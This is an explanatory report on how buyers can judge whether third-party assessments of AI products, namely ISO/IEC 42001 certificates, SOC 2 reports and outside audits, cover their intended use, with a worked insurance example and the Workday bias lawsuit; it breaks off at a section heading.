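# Third-Party Assessments of AI Systems and Whether They Cover the Buyer's Use

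## What a third-party assessment is and how its scope is set

A third-party assessment is an examination of a product or an organisation by a body that neither makes the product nor buys it. Companies that sell AI products (vendors) show the results to organisations that may acquire those products (buyers), usually as certificates, audit reports or test scores. Aviation and pharmaceuticals have long relied on outside checks. Third-party assessment of AI is newer, and many people want more of it. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties nonprofit, reviews a year's worth of American bills, executive actions and industry plans. CDT expects outsiders to have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than a vendor's own staff. It also warns that it is hard to foresee how people will use a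 system in different settings.

An assessor examines one version of a product, in one setting, for certain risks, and the buyer may run something rather different. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how customers misread the results. An evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, tests, and issues a favourable report, and customers take the limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Avani Desai has a commercial interest in the subject because she heads Schellman, which sells AI assessments, but she is right that buyers can conclude little from the label "third-party" alone. The White House accord of September 2026 calls on large AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but it does not define who qualifies or what independence requires.

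### First, second and third parties

The standard vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write international technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sorts assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product examines it, such as the buyer or a consumer group. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a laboratory that tests a sample toy for heavy metals and belongs to neither the toy maker nor the toy buyer.

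An outside assessor is not necessarily a third party. A consultant who runs a vendor's internal audit under the vendor's control does first-party work, and an auditor whom a buyer sends to inspect a supplier does second-party work.

Writers on AI often use these terms differently from ISO/IEC. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, call an assessor a second party if it has a contract with the company it examines, and keep "third party" for reviewers with no such contract. A certification firm that a vendor hires and pays is therefore a third party under the ISO/IEC definition but a second party under theirs, though they admit that the line is not clear-cut in practice. A buyer who reads "third-party" on a vendor's website is safest assuming the ISO/IEC meaning, under which the vendor may well have chosen and paid the assessor.

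ISO/IEC's definition of independence is also narrow, covering only freedom from another party's control or authority. An assessor can meet that definition and still hope to be hired again next year, so buyers also need to know about its financial, commercial and personal ties. Researchers have run experiments to test how much payment influences auditors.

### What the assessor does and signs

Performance testing is the most direct kind of assessment. The tester determines one or more characteristics of the product by a set procedure, for example by asking a chatbot 1,000 questions and counting the correct answers. The tester signs a record of the results, and judges whether a score such as 92% is good enough for a particular purpose only if somebody has supplied a threshold. Researchers call the test an external validation when the test data come from a different place or time than the data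 used to build the model.

Software buyers usually encounter attestation as an accountant's signed opinion on whether a company's statement about its controls is fair. A control is a rule, procedure or technical safeguard meant to reduce a stated risk. (ISO/IEC use "attestation" more broadly, for any formal statement that something has met its requirements.) Under *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, part of the American rules for this work, the accountant gathers enough evidence for "reasonable assurance" that the subject, measured against the criteria, is free from material misstatement, and then gives an opinion in a written report. Accountants also offer two lighter services, which can produce documents on the same firm's letterhead as an examination. In a review, the accountant does less work and offers less assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant performs a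 list of steps and reports the findings without giving an opinion.

Certification is closer to a pass-or-fail decision. A third party formally states that a product, process, service, person or management system meets specified requirements. The certificate is normally valid for a set time, during which the certifier repeats some checks (ISO/IEC calls this surveillance) and can suspend or withdraw it. The first thing for a buyer to check is which of these was certified. A certificate for a company's management system covers how the company runs itself, and the certifier may never have measured the accuracy of anything the company sells. A statement of conformity also does not, by itself, give the buyer a legal guarantee.

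An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines the assessor, not the AI product. Accreditation formally recognises the assessor's competence, impartiality and consistency in performing specific activities, so a firm accredited to audit information security has not thereby shown that it can test a medical model.

### The parts of an assessment and who fixes them

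Masomo Msingi's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* sets out the five elements that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board requires in any such engagement: a relationship among three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report. For a buyer, the useful version of this list is subject, criteria, evidence, period and conclusion.

The vendor normally chooses what is assessed. Accountants distinguish the engaging party, who hires the assessor, from the responsible party, who answers for the subject matter; both terms appear in CAMICO's *Definitions of terms relevant to attestation engagements*. A vendor that commissions a report on itself is both. It usually also proposes the period the report covers. Under the AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016), an American text that later rules have replaced, the company's written statement identified what the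 company was presenting and the date or period it covered.

The criteria an assessor judges against may come from a standards body, a legislature or a "scheme owner", the organisation that maintains a certification programme. ISO/IEC allow the scheme owner to be a trade association or the assessing body itself. The choice of method can decide the result. When an outside monitor examined the lending company Upstart for fairness, the monitor and the company could not agree on how to allow for statistical uncertainty when deciding whether an equally accurate but less discriminatory model existed.

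The assessor chooses what evidence to seek, within whatever the vendor makes available. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, separates two jobs that often share a name: generating new facts, as a tester does, and analysing existing evidence, as a reviewer does. Buck also points to reports whose conclusions rest on facts they leave out. Readers of such reports have to trust the assessor's judgement as well as its honesty. The assessor alone should decide the conclusion, and Desai adds that the assessor must be free to report unfavourable findings.

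On this account, the buyer usually has no part in setting the assessment's scope, but it can. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, told a regulator that where no contract, law or regulation requires a specific type of engagement, the party commissioning the work and the information needs of the report's users generally influence the type (CAQ, 2022). So a buyer with enough bargaining power can write its needs into the contract. The US government went further in 2022, when Meta settled a Justice Department case about discriminatory housing advertisements. The settlement named the metrics, listed the information Meta had to hand over, let the government object to Meta's choice of reviewer, and sent disputes to a court.

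### Comparing scope with a use case

The scope of an assessment is everything it covered, which also determines what it left out. A use case is how the buyer will run the product: the task, users, data, settings and surroundings. Scope and use case can be compared only one element at a time.

Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant to handle claims by chat and telephone, and the vendor provides a favourable report. The mismatches below between the report and the insurer's planned use are invented but typical.

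| Part of scope | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Product and version | The assessor tested version 3. The vendor now supplies version 4, which runs on a different underlying model. |
| Functions switched on | The assessor examined draft replies for staff to send. The insurer will let the assistant send them itself. |
| Connected tools and data | The test system could read sample claims. The insurer's system will also be able to make payments. |
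| People affected | The testers wrote in fluent English. Many of the insurer's customers speak it as a second language. |
| Surroundings | A trained clerk checked every answer during the test. The insurer has no clerks on duty at night. |
| Risks considered | The assessor looked for leaks of personal data. The insurer worries most about valid claims that the assistant refuses. |
| Dates | The report covers January to June. The insurer will switch the assistant on the following February. |

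Some of these compound. An assistant that can only read data and draft replies does limited damage when it is wrong, because a clerk can catch the error before it reaches the customer. If the assistant can also send replies and make payments without a clerk's review, the same error rate does more damage. A report on each piece separately would not reveal that.

The version assessed is the part of the scope most likely to become outdated without anyone noticing. In *Assessing AI*, a study for CDT, Bogen (2025) asks assessors to disclose which version they examined and notes that outsiders may not realise when a frequently updated system has changed in a way that matters. Small edits to a prompt can also change a generative model's output, so a vendor could alter the assistant's behaviour without changing the model's name or number.

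A report can still be useful when its scope doesn't fully match the buyer's use. Results for version 3 are some evidence about version 4, and stronger evidence if the vendor can show that little has changed. But the insurer learns nothing from the report about wrongly refused claims, because the assessor never considered that risk.

### Whether a control exists, whether staff followed it, whether the product works

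Vendors' documents often combine three questions that each need separate evidence. For example, a rule might require a person to approve any payout above $1,000 that the insurer's assistant proposes.

An assessor can find out whether the control exists by reading the policy and checking the software's settings on a single day. Finding out whether staff followed it requires records over a period. The assessor might take a sample of large payouts from six months and check that each was approved. Testing whether the assistant handles claims well enough requires running claims with known correct outcomes through it, counting the errors, and deciding how many the insurer can tolerate.

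A good answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a good answer to the next. Staff may have followed the approval rule by clicking to approve every payout in the sample without reading any of them, which protected nobody. Or they may have read each one carefully while the assistant refused one valid claim in ten. The approval rule doesn't cover those refusals, because a refused claim produces no payout to approve.

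Sources describe this distinction in different terms. Groves and colleagues contrast a compliance audit, which can show whether an organisation has completed certain processes, with a technical audit of a system's inputs and outputs. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rubric that rates both the maturity of the process used to design, develop and deploy a system and the quality of the resulting outcomes. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for outside testing, contrasts an audit of a company's paperwork with a "crash-test of the product". ISO/IEC make a related distinction between verification, which confirms that claims about past events or results are true, and validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. Verification can establish whether clerks approved payouts last spring, but the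 insurer's decision to buy depends on validation for its own intended use.

Bogen adds that the people involved in a test should define the acceptable range of results beforehand. Otherwise, an assessor can explain away a bad result.

### Breadth and independence

Bogen's study also places any assessment on two axes. One is breadth of inquiry, which she divides into four bands. Exploratory work has no fixed list of harms. In one such study, developers and social scientists looked at how an AI system fitted into a hospital and learned how much it relied on nurses to interpret and pass on its recommendations. Structured work follows a set list, like the 21 categories used in a public exercise at the DEFCON conference, where participants attacked AI models to find faults. Focused work studies a single harm by several methods. Specific work measures one defined thing, often against a threshold.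 The Gender Shades study, for example, compared error rates in face-analysis products across gender and skin tone. Its researchers credit the approach with prompting three major providers to shrink the gaps.

Narrow measurements are easy to compare between vendors and prompt action, but they miss whatever lies outside the metric. Bogen's talk on the same framework, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), places New York City's audit law for hiring tools at the specific end and calls it poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. A broad, open-ended inquiry, however, gives a company room to avoid the topics that would embarrass it most.

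The other axis is independence, from low (the vendor's own developers) through medium (usually an outside firm under contract, though an internal audit team can qualify) to high (journalists, academics and others whom the vendor cannot constrain). Bogen looks past the job titles to four things:

- how far the vendor controls which systems the assessor examines
- how far it controls the questions
- whether and how fully the findings come out
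- whether the assessor wants a lasting relationship with the vendor or with companies like it

Most of what vendors hand to buyers falls in the middle, since a contract lies behind it.

Assessors who are more independent of the vendor tend to have less access to the system. Insiders can inspect the model's internals, question the engineers and test a product before release. Outsiders with no relationship to the vendor often have only the public version and its outputs, and they usually begin work after release, when harm may already have occurred. A system can pass a statistical test for bias while relying on stereotypes that never show in its outputs. A contract with the vendor gives the assessor some of an insider's access, but also a reason to soften the findings.

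Contract terms can improve that bargain. Bogen compares two outside audits of hiring software companies. The auditing firm ORCAA examined HireVue's assessments, and HireVue required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, which did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced the wording. Academic researchers examined the other company, pymetrics. They made the contract, audit protocol and budget public, and took the money as a research grant to their university before delivering results. The contract barred pymetrics from editing or limiting the findings, except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the apparent conflict of interest. Both companies paid to have their claims about bias checked, but readers have much more information for judging the pymetrics audit.

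To keep her grid simple, Bogen leaves out some distinctions, including whether an assessment happens before or after deployment, and whether it examines the technical artefact, the people and institutions around it, or the company's procedures. These distinctions can matter more to a buyer than either axis of the grid. Even a fully independent and very broad assessment of the claims assistant before its release would not have covered the insurer's payment system or night shift.

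## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI management

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and certifiers issue certificates against it to companies that build, sell or use AI. A certificate covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, objectives and processes for that work. AI models and products cannot hold one.

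The requirements are the same in every country. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), which European standards bodies approved without modification in March 2026. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* points out that the standard deals mainly with an organisation's practices, while the EU's AI Act targets individual AI systems. European approval therefore did not make it a product standard.

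### Role, scope, risks and controls

The organisation first works out its role. *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis*, which the British certifier ISOQAR wrote for its clients, defines a producer as an organisation that designs, develops, tests and deploys AI products, a provider as one that supplies them, and a user as one that uses them. Many companies have more than one role. Gierl (2026) explains in *ISO 42001* that the role changes what the auditors look at. A provider's risk assessment concentrates on the AI system itself, including biased algorithms, the origin of the training data and performance that drifts over time, while a user's concentrates on what it does with the system, such as staff relying too heavily on its answers. If the vendor of the insurer's claims assistant holds a certificate as a provider, the auditors had no reason to examine how the insurer's staff will work with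 the assistant.

Next, the organisation must set the boundaries of its management system under clause 4.3, considering its own circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, and record them in a scope statement. The boundaries can be narrow. According to the AIQI Consortium, the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger company, and a new firm may qualify before it is fully operational if its policies and procedures are in place. ISOQAR tells its clients that the certifier must make sure their risk assessment extends to the stated boundaries. However, clause 4.3 doesn't require a vendor to include every product it sells.

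Within those boundaries, the organisation carries out two assessments. In the risk assessment, it identifies what could go wrong, estimates the consequences and, where applicable, the likelihood, and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it sets itself. In the impact assessment, it considers how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, given the setting in which the system runs. A vendor with thousands of customers will probably have to assess typical settings. The organisation must document the results of both assessments, but it can decide which outsiders see the impact assessment.

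The organisation then chooses controls. Annex A of the standard lists 38 under nine headings, which range from AI policy to relationships with customers. Most require the organisation to define, document or assess something. Under control A.6.2.4, for example, it must define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system, and specify criteria for using those measures. A vendor could satisfy this control by documenting and testing for its own accuracy threshold, whether that was 80% or 99%. The organisation can also leave out controls, because the annex is a reference list. Google, which holds a certificate, acknowledges in Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard mandates no specific AI controls.

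The Statement of Applicability records which controls the organisation considers necessary, which it excluded, and why. The organisation may exclude a control because the risk assessment found no need for it, and may exclude it for one AI system but keep it for others. Gierl calls this statement the auditor's primary starting point, and it should probably be the buyer's too. If the vendor of the claims assistant had excluded control A.6.2.8, on keeping logs of events while the system is in use, the certificate would not have to mention the exclusion. The insurer would discover only from the Statement of Applicability that it had no assurance about the logs it would need to reconstruct why the assistant refused a claim.

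### The two-stage audit and yearly surveillance

Certifiers audit in two stages, which *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes from the certifier's side. (Tamura and Gierl both work for Schellman, the firm that Avani Desai heads.) Stage 1 typically takes one or two days. The auditors read the scope, policies, assessment methods and Statement of Applicability to check whether the management system's design meets the standard. Stage 2 usually follows four to twelve weeks later and takes three to nine days or more. The auditors review documents and meet the people responsible for each control to check whether the organisation runs the system as designed.

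Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* lists system testing among the kinds of evidence an auditor may collect, so an audit can go beyond reviewing documents. However, auditors test for conformity with the standard, which sets no minimum accuracy or maximum error rate for any product.

The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year in between. Tamura says that a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit and often checks only a sample of controls, whereas the initial audit covers all the Annex A controls in scope. Public announcements can make the two hard to tell apart. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reported in 2026 that the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot had won recertification for the second year running. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* identifies the same event,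 in March 2026, as a surveillance audit.

On a Google certificate for ISO 9001, the related standard for quality management, EY CertifyPoint warns that because of the limits of sampling, the document is not meant to express any assurance about the certified organisation's performance. The same reasoning applies to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, since the auditors work in much the same way.

### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

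A vendor picks its own certifier, and accreditation is meant to give buyers a reason to trust that choice. Schellman, which certified Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American member of the International Accreditation Forum. Every country with a member of that forum recognises Schellman's certificates as valid, according to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, named the same certifier and accreditor when it announced its own certificate.

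Accreditation bodies already judged certifiers of management systems against a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025 ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), usually known as ISO/IEC 42006, added rules for AI:

- A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection".
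- Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. The team as a whole must be able to trace a harmful incident back to the part of the management system responsible.
- The certifier may not outsource the work.
- Before the audit, the client must declare any records, source code or data that it will keep from the auditors. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit adequately without them, the audit doesn't go ahead.
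- The certificate must give the version of the Statement of Applicability behind it, and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

The last two rules help buyers most. A buyer can use the version number to request the matching Statement of Applicability, and a vendor that puts an "ISO 42001 certified" badge on a product contradicts its own certificate. ISO/IEC allow a separate product-certification scheme to reuse the management audit, but that scheme must still assess the product under its own rules.

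The competence rules are more modest, requiring one year of work related to AI, which is not much for someone judging how a company develops large models. During a transition period that can run into 2027, a lead auditor may also count three information-security audits in place of three AI audits. The rules on consulting stop a certifier from auditing its own advice, but the certifier still depends on the vendor for business.

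AWS gained its certificate in November 2024, Anthropic announced one in January 2025, and Microsoft 365 Copilot followed in March 2025 (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). All three certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006, so a buyer could reasonably ask whether the certifier followed that standard at the latest surveillance audit.

### Three published scopes and one purchase

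Suppose the insurer now plans for its assistant to listen to telephone calls, read scanned claim forms, answer customers and pay small claims without a clerk's approval. The insurer could build the assistant with AWS services or Microsoft's tools, or buy it from ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work. All three vendors hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

ServiceNow publishes the most complete wording of a certificate's scope. Its certificate is limited to the management system supporting "ServiceNow AI", including agents, tools and utilities that use its own or other companies' models. The certificate covers ServiceNow as an AI producer and provider, in accordance with version 1.0 of its Statement of Applicability, dated 22 August 2025.

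AWS lists services by name, and Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* gives four: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for companies; Amazon Textract, which reads documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as covered by the company's AI management system. Help Net Security reports that the same system now also covers Copilot Studio, which customers use to build their own agents.

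The table compares this published wording with the insurer's plan. The certificates themselves may be more detailed, and AWS and Microsoft let customers download theirs.

| Part of the insurer's plan | ServiceNow | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | Named, as agents | Named, if built on Bedrock or Q Business | Named, if built in Copilot Studio |
| Telephone speech and scanned forms | Not named separately | Named (Transcribe and Textract) | Not named separately |
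| An agent that makes payments | Agents named, payments not | No agent service among the four | Agent-building tool named, payments not |
| Underlying model | The vendor's own and other companies' models, none by name | No model named | Several models, which changed between audits |
| Vendor's sites and support staff | No sites named | No sites named | No sites named |
| Controls excluded | Look up version 1.0 of the statement | No version given | No version given |
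| Insurer's settings, staff and payment limits | Outside | Outside | Outside |

A buyer might assume that "Bedrock" in the AWS column includes Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's separate service for running agents. In the list of services covered by its other ISO certificates, AWS enters AgentCore separately from Bedrock and excludes Bedrock Marketplace. The insurer should check that the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lists AgentCore by name before relying on the certificate for the payments.

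Microsoft's product names are easy to confuse as well. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, counted eight certified Microsoft products by May 2026, seven of them with "Copilot" in the name. Microsoft obtained a separate certificate for Security Copilot and the models in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for developers. An insurer that receives a certificate for "Copilot" needs to check which product it covers.

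None of the three published scopes names a site, which may matter if support staff in another country will be able to read customers' medical details. A scope statement can include locations. One of Sensiba's two samples gives the company's headquarters and mentions remote employees around the world, while the other names no location.

Google Cloud's certificate covers all of Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Anthropic's announcement of its certificate refers to "our AI management system" and names no product, so a buyer has to open the certificate in the company's Trust Center to learn what it covers.

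The bottom row of the table would be the same for almost any vendor. AWS tells customers that using its services does not make them certified. Microsoft lets customers use its certificate in their own compliance work, but makes them responsible for hiring an assessor to examine their organisation and implementation. The insurer is therefore responsible for the claims assistant's payment limits, the night shift and the quality of its own data.

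### Workday and *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen job applicants. In June 2025, the company announced two outside assessments of its AI governance programme (Workday, 2025). Schellman had certified the programme to ISO/IEC 42001. Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, had attested that it aligned with the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. The framework is voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing the risks of AI, with no pass mark. Workday called both results "accreditations", though the term properly describes Schellman's status as a certifier.

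The assessors' own statements are about governance. In remarks that Workday published, Mandy Pote of Coalfire credited the company with a strong programme, internal expertise, and clear documentation and evidence for its risk practices. Workday went a little further on its blog, saying the evaluations validated its commitment to responsible AI, "including fairness testing". A commitment to test for fairness is useful, but an employer would also want to see the results.

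Workday was already defending a lawsuit about its hiring software when it announced its certificate. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025, four weeks before the announcement, the court gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination. A federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The allegations include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*.

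The parties are now disputing who may sue together. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. A hearing on the collective is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

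The three features at issue are Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says in its brief that two companies built them using different training data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. If customers do configure the features themselves, the same feature could treat applicants differently at two employers, and a single audit of Workday's management could not reveal the difference.

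To decide whether a feature put older applicants at a disadvantage, someone has to establish which applicants it scored or ranked, under which employer's settings, and how the outcomes differed by age. Schellman and Coalfire instead examined how Workday governs AI. They finished by June 2025, but the proposed classes cover six years of applications, and more than four of those years must have come before the certificate. The certificate would therefore not be the reason for a Workday win, and Schellman could still have been right that the management system met the standard even if Workday lost.

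The certificate is still relevant to an employer. Control A.5.4 calls for an organisation to assess and document how its AI systems could affect individuals and groups, and A.6.2.4 calls for it to define how it validates them. If Workday included both controls, it should have records about these features. An employer could ask to see those records, check that the scope statement covers all three features, and request selection rates by group for the employer's own settings, the kind of figure that bias audits of hiring tools report.

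### The defence of certifying management

The best argument for these certificates is that the audits check whether a vendor keeps finding and correcting problems after the auditors leave. A test score applies only to the version tested, and vendors now replace the models inside their products several times during a typical contract. Between Copilot's first certificate and the audit of March 2026, Microsoft began using models from several suppliers, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the default and Anthropic's Claude as an option. An accuracy test from early 2025 would have been of little use to a buyer assessing the changed product. But Microsoft's process for handling such changes was still in place, and Help Net Security describes parts of it: security and privacy reviews of outside model suppliers before integration, and a new procedure for identifying possible harms before release.

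The standard requires the vendor to monitor its management system's performance, audit itself at planned intervals and report the results to top management. When something fails to meet a requirement, clause 10.2 requires the vendor to correct it, find the cause, look for similar failures elsewhere, review whether the correction worked, and keep evidence of each failure and of the result. A surveillance auditor can pick one failure and follow it through those steps. For a buyer who expects to use a product for five years, this process for handling failures may matter more than a good score in the first month. The buyer can get the score separately, for example from the testing behind AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents.

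This defence is sound, but it depends on what the vendor counts as a failure. Clause 10.2 applies to a "nonconformity", meaning an unfulfilled requirement. If the vendor of the claims assistant never set a limit on wrongly refused claims, its staff might see one refusal in ten as normal and correct nothing. The definition of a requirement includes "generally implied" expectations, so an auditor could still object, but would have no set limit to cite.

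A spotless audit is also hard to interpret. Microsoft's auditor recorded no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement in two consecutive audits. That could mean the management system is very good or that the auditors didn't look in the right places. Either way, the buyer sees no example of the vendor correcting a mistake. The insurer would learn more by asking its vendor to describe one problem from the past year, including when staff noticed it, what caused it, which other products they checked, and how they know the correction worked. A certified vendor has to keep records of its nonconformities and corrections, so it should be able to answer.

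## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on the controls that a service company uses to protect and process its customers' data. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed. Large American companies expect a SOC 2 report from almost any software supplier, so an AI vendor may well have one before anyone has assessed its AI.

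Vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but the report is an attestation, as Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. State law requires a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) to do the work, and the report offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. However, SOC 2 examinations may cover quite different things at different companies, so a buyer learns very little from a badge on a website. The buyer has to read the report, which vendors usually share only under a confidentiality agreement.

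### The description, the categories and the opinion

The vendor's management writes the system description. It covers the services, software, staff, procedures and data that make up the system, the system's boundaries, and the vendor's promises to its customers. Management also signs a statement that the description is fair and the controls are sound. The AICPA's description criteria specify what the description must contain. According to BDO's summary, the AICPA's current guidance on those criteria extends to the vendor's risk assessment process and specific risks.

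A buyer should start with the description. If a vendor sells six products and describes five, a favourable opinion doesn't apply to the sixth. The insurer that plans to buy an AI claims assistant would need to find the assistant named there, or at least the platform it runs on and some mention of the AI model.

The auditor judges the controls against the trust services criteria, which the AICPA divides into five categories.

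| Category | What the controls should achieve | What the insurer might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Keep out people with no right to enter | Who can open customers' claims |
| Availability | Keep the system running as promised | What happens if the assistant fails at night |
| Processing integrity | Make processing complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised | How the vendor catches wrong payments |
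| Confidentiality | Protect information that the vendor has agreed to keep confidential | Whether the vendor deletes claim files on time |
| Privacy | Handle personal information properly from collection to disposal | What the vendor does with medical details |

The vendor normally chooses which of the five categories the report covers. KSM's *What's New With SOC 2* says the choice is the service company's "in theory", and adds that the auditor has a duty of accurate disclosure about the vendor's commitments and the controls that support them. Pawlicki confirms that an engagement can cover one category, all five or any combination. Every engagement includes a set of "common criteria", and many vendors choose security alone because these criteria make up that whole category. The insurer would learn from such a report how well the vendor protects claims from intruders, but not whether the assistant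 settles those claims correctly.

The auditor measures processing integrity, which sounds closer to what the insurer needs, against the vendor's own objectives and commitments. If the vendor promised only that the assistant would answer every claim within a minute, a fast assistant with poor judgement could meet the promise. The auditor also examines the controls around the assistant rather than its answers. State of AI, an anonymous website, quotes the audit firm Linford & Co as saying that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around an AI system but cannot give it on the system's output. The site is a weak source, but the statement fits the way these reports work.

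In the opinion, the auditor states whether the description is fair and whether the controls, as designed, would provide reasonable assurance that the vendor meets its commitments under the chosen criteria. Depending on the type of report, the auditor also states whether the controls worked in practice.

### Type I, Type II and exceptions

A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on the vendor's description of its system and the design of its controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months. For example, if the vendor requires two engineers to approve any change to the assistant's instructions, the auditor might sample 25 changes from the period and check whether each had both approvals.

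The Type II report lists each control, the auditor's test and the result. If 2 of the 25 changes had only one approval, the auditor records an exception. An exception doesn't necessarily change the auditor's opinion, because another control may have limited the damage. A report can list several exceptions and still have an unqualified, or "clean", opinion. A qualified opinion means the controls were satisfactory apart from a stated problem. An adverse opinion means the problems were too serious and widespread for a qualified opinion, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

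The list of exceptions is often more useful to a buyer than the opinion. The auditor might give a clean opinion whether the exception was unapproved changes to the assistant's instructions or a late background check on a new salesperson, but the unapproved changes would matter much more to the insurer. Even a report with no exceptions may leave some controls untested. If the vendor had no security incident during the period, for example, the auditor had no real incident response to test.

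Vendors may add their own explanations of exceptions at the back of the report, in a section that the auditor's opinion does not cover. Vendor management also issues "bridge letters" stating that nothing important has changed since the audit period ended, but no auditor has tested these letters. An insurer that receives a report for January to June and switches the assistant on the following February would be relying on such a letter to cover the more than seven months after the audit period.

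### Carved-out suppliers and the customer's own controls

Few vendors run an AI product entirely by themselves. The claims assistant might run on a cloud company's servers and send the text of each claim to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. SOC 2 has two methods for handling a supplier whose controls the vendor depends on. Under the inclusive method, the description includes the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor tests them, which requires the supplier's cooperation. Under the much more common carve-out method, the vendor names the service it receives and the kinds of control it assumes the supplier has, but the auditor does not test those controls.

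A carve-out is legitimate and sensible, since the auditors of a thousand software vendors can't all inspect the same data centre. But for an AI product, it may exclude what the buyer most wants to know about. The model provider decides how long it stores prompts, whether its staff can read them and when it retires a version of the model. If the vendor carves out the provider, the insurer needs the provider's own SOC 2 report on the service the vendor uses, since a report on the provider's consumer chatbot may not cover its service for developers. The provider's report may also carve out its cloud host.

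The audit still covers the vendor's oversight of its suppliers. The auditor might check that somebody at the vendor reads the model provider's SOC 2 report every year and follows up on any exceptions in it. The carve-outs may not include every supplier, because the vendor has to list one only if the vendor's own controls are not enough to meet its commitments. The insurer should therefore ask directly which companies receive the text of its claims.

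The other gap is that a SOC 2 audit doesn't check what the buyer does. The report usually lists "complementary user entity controls", which customers must carry out for the vendor's controls to achieve their purpose, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave, protecting passwords and choosing suitable settings. The auditor's opinion assumes that customers do these things.

For most software this list is routine housekeeping, but for an AI agent it can mean that the report doesn't apply to the buyer's use. The vendor of the claims assistant might state in the report that customers review each draft decision before it goes out. The insurer plans to let the assistant send decisions itself, at hours when no clerks are working, so a control that the vendor's design relied on would be missing. The report would not have misled the insurer, because it disclosed the condition, but the insurer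 could not fairly cite the clean opinion as evidence about its own arrangement.

### What DeepDelver alleged

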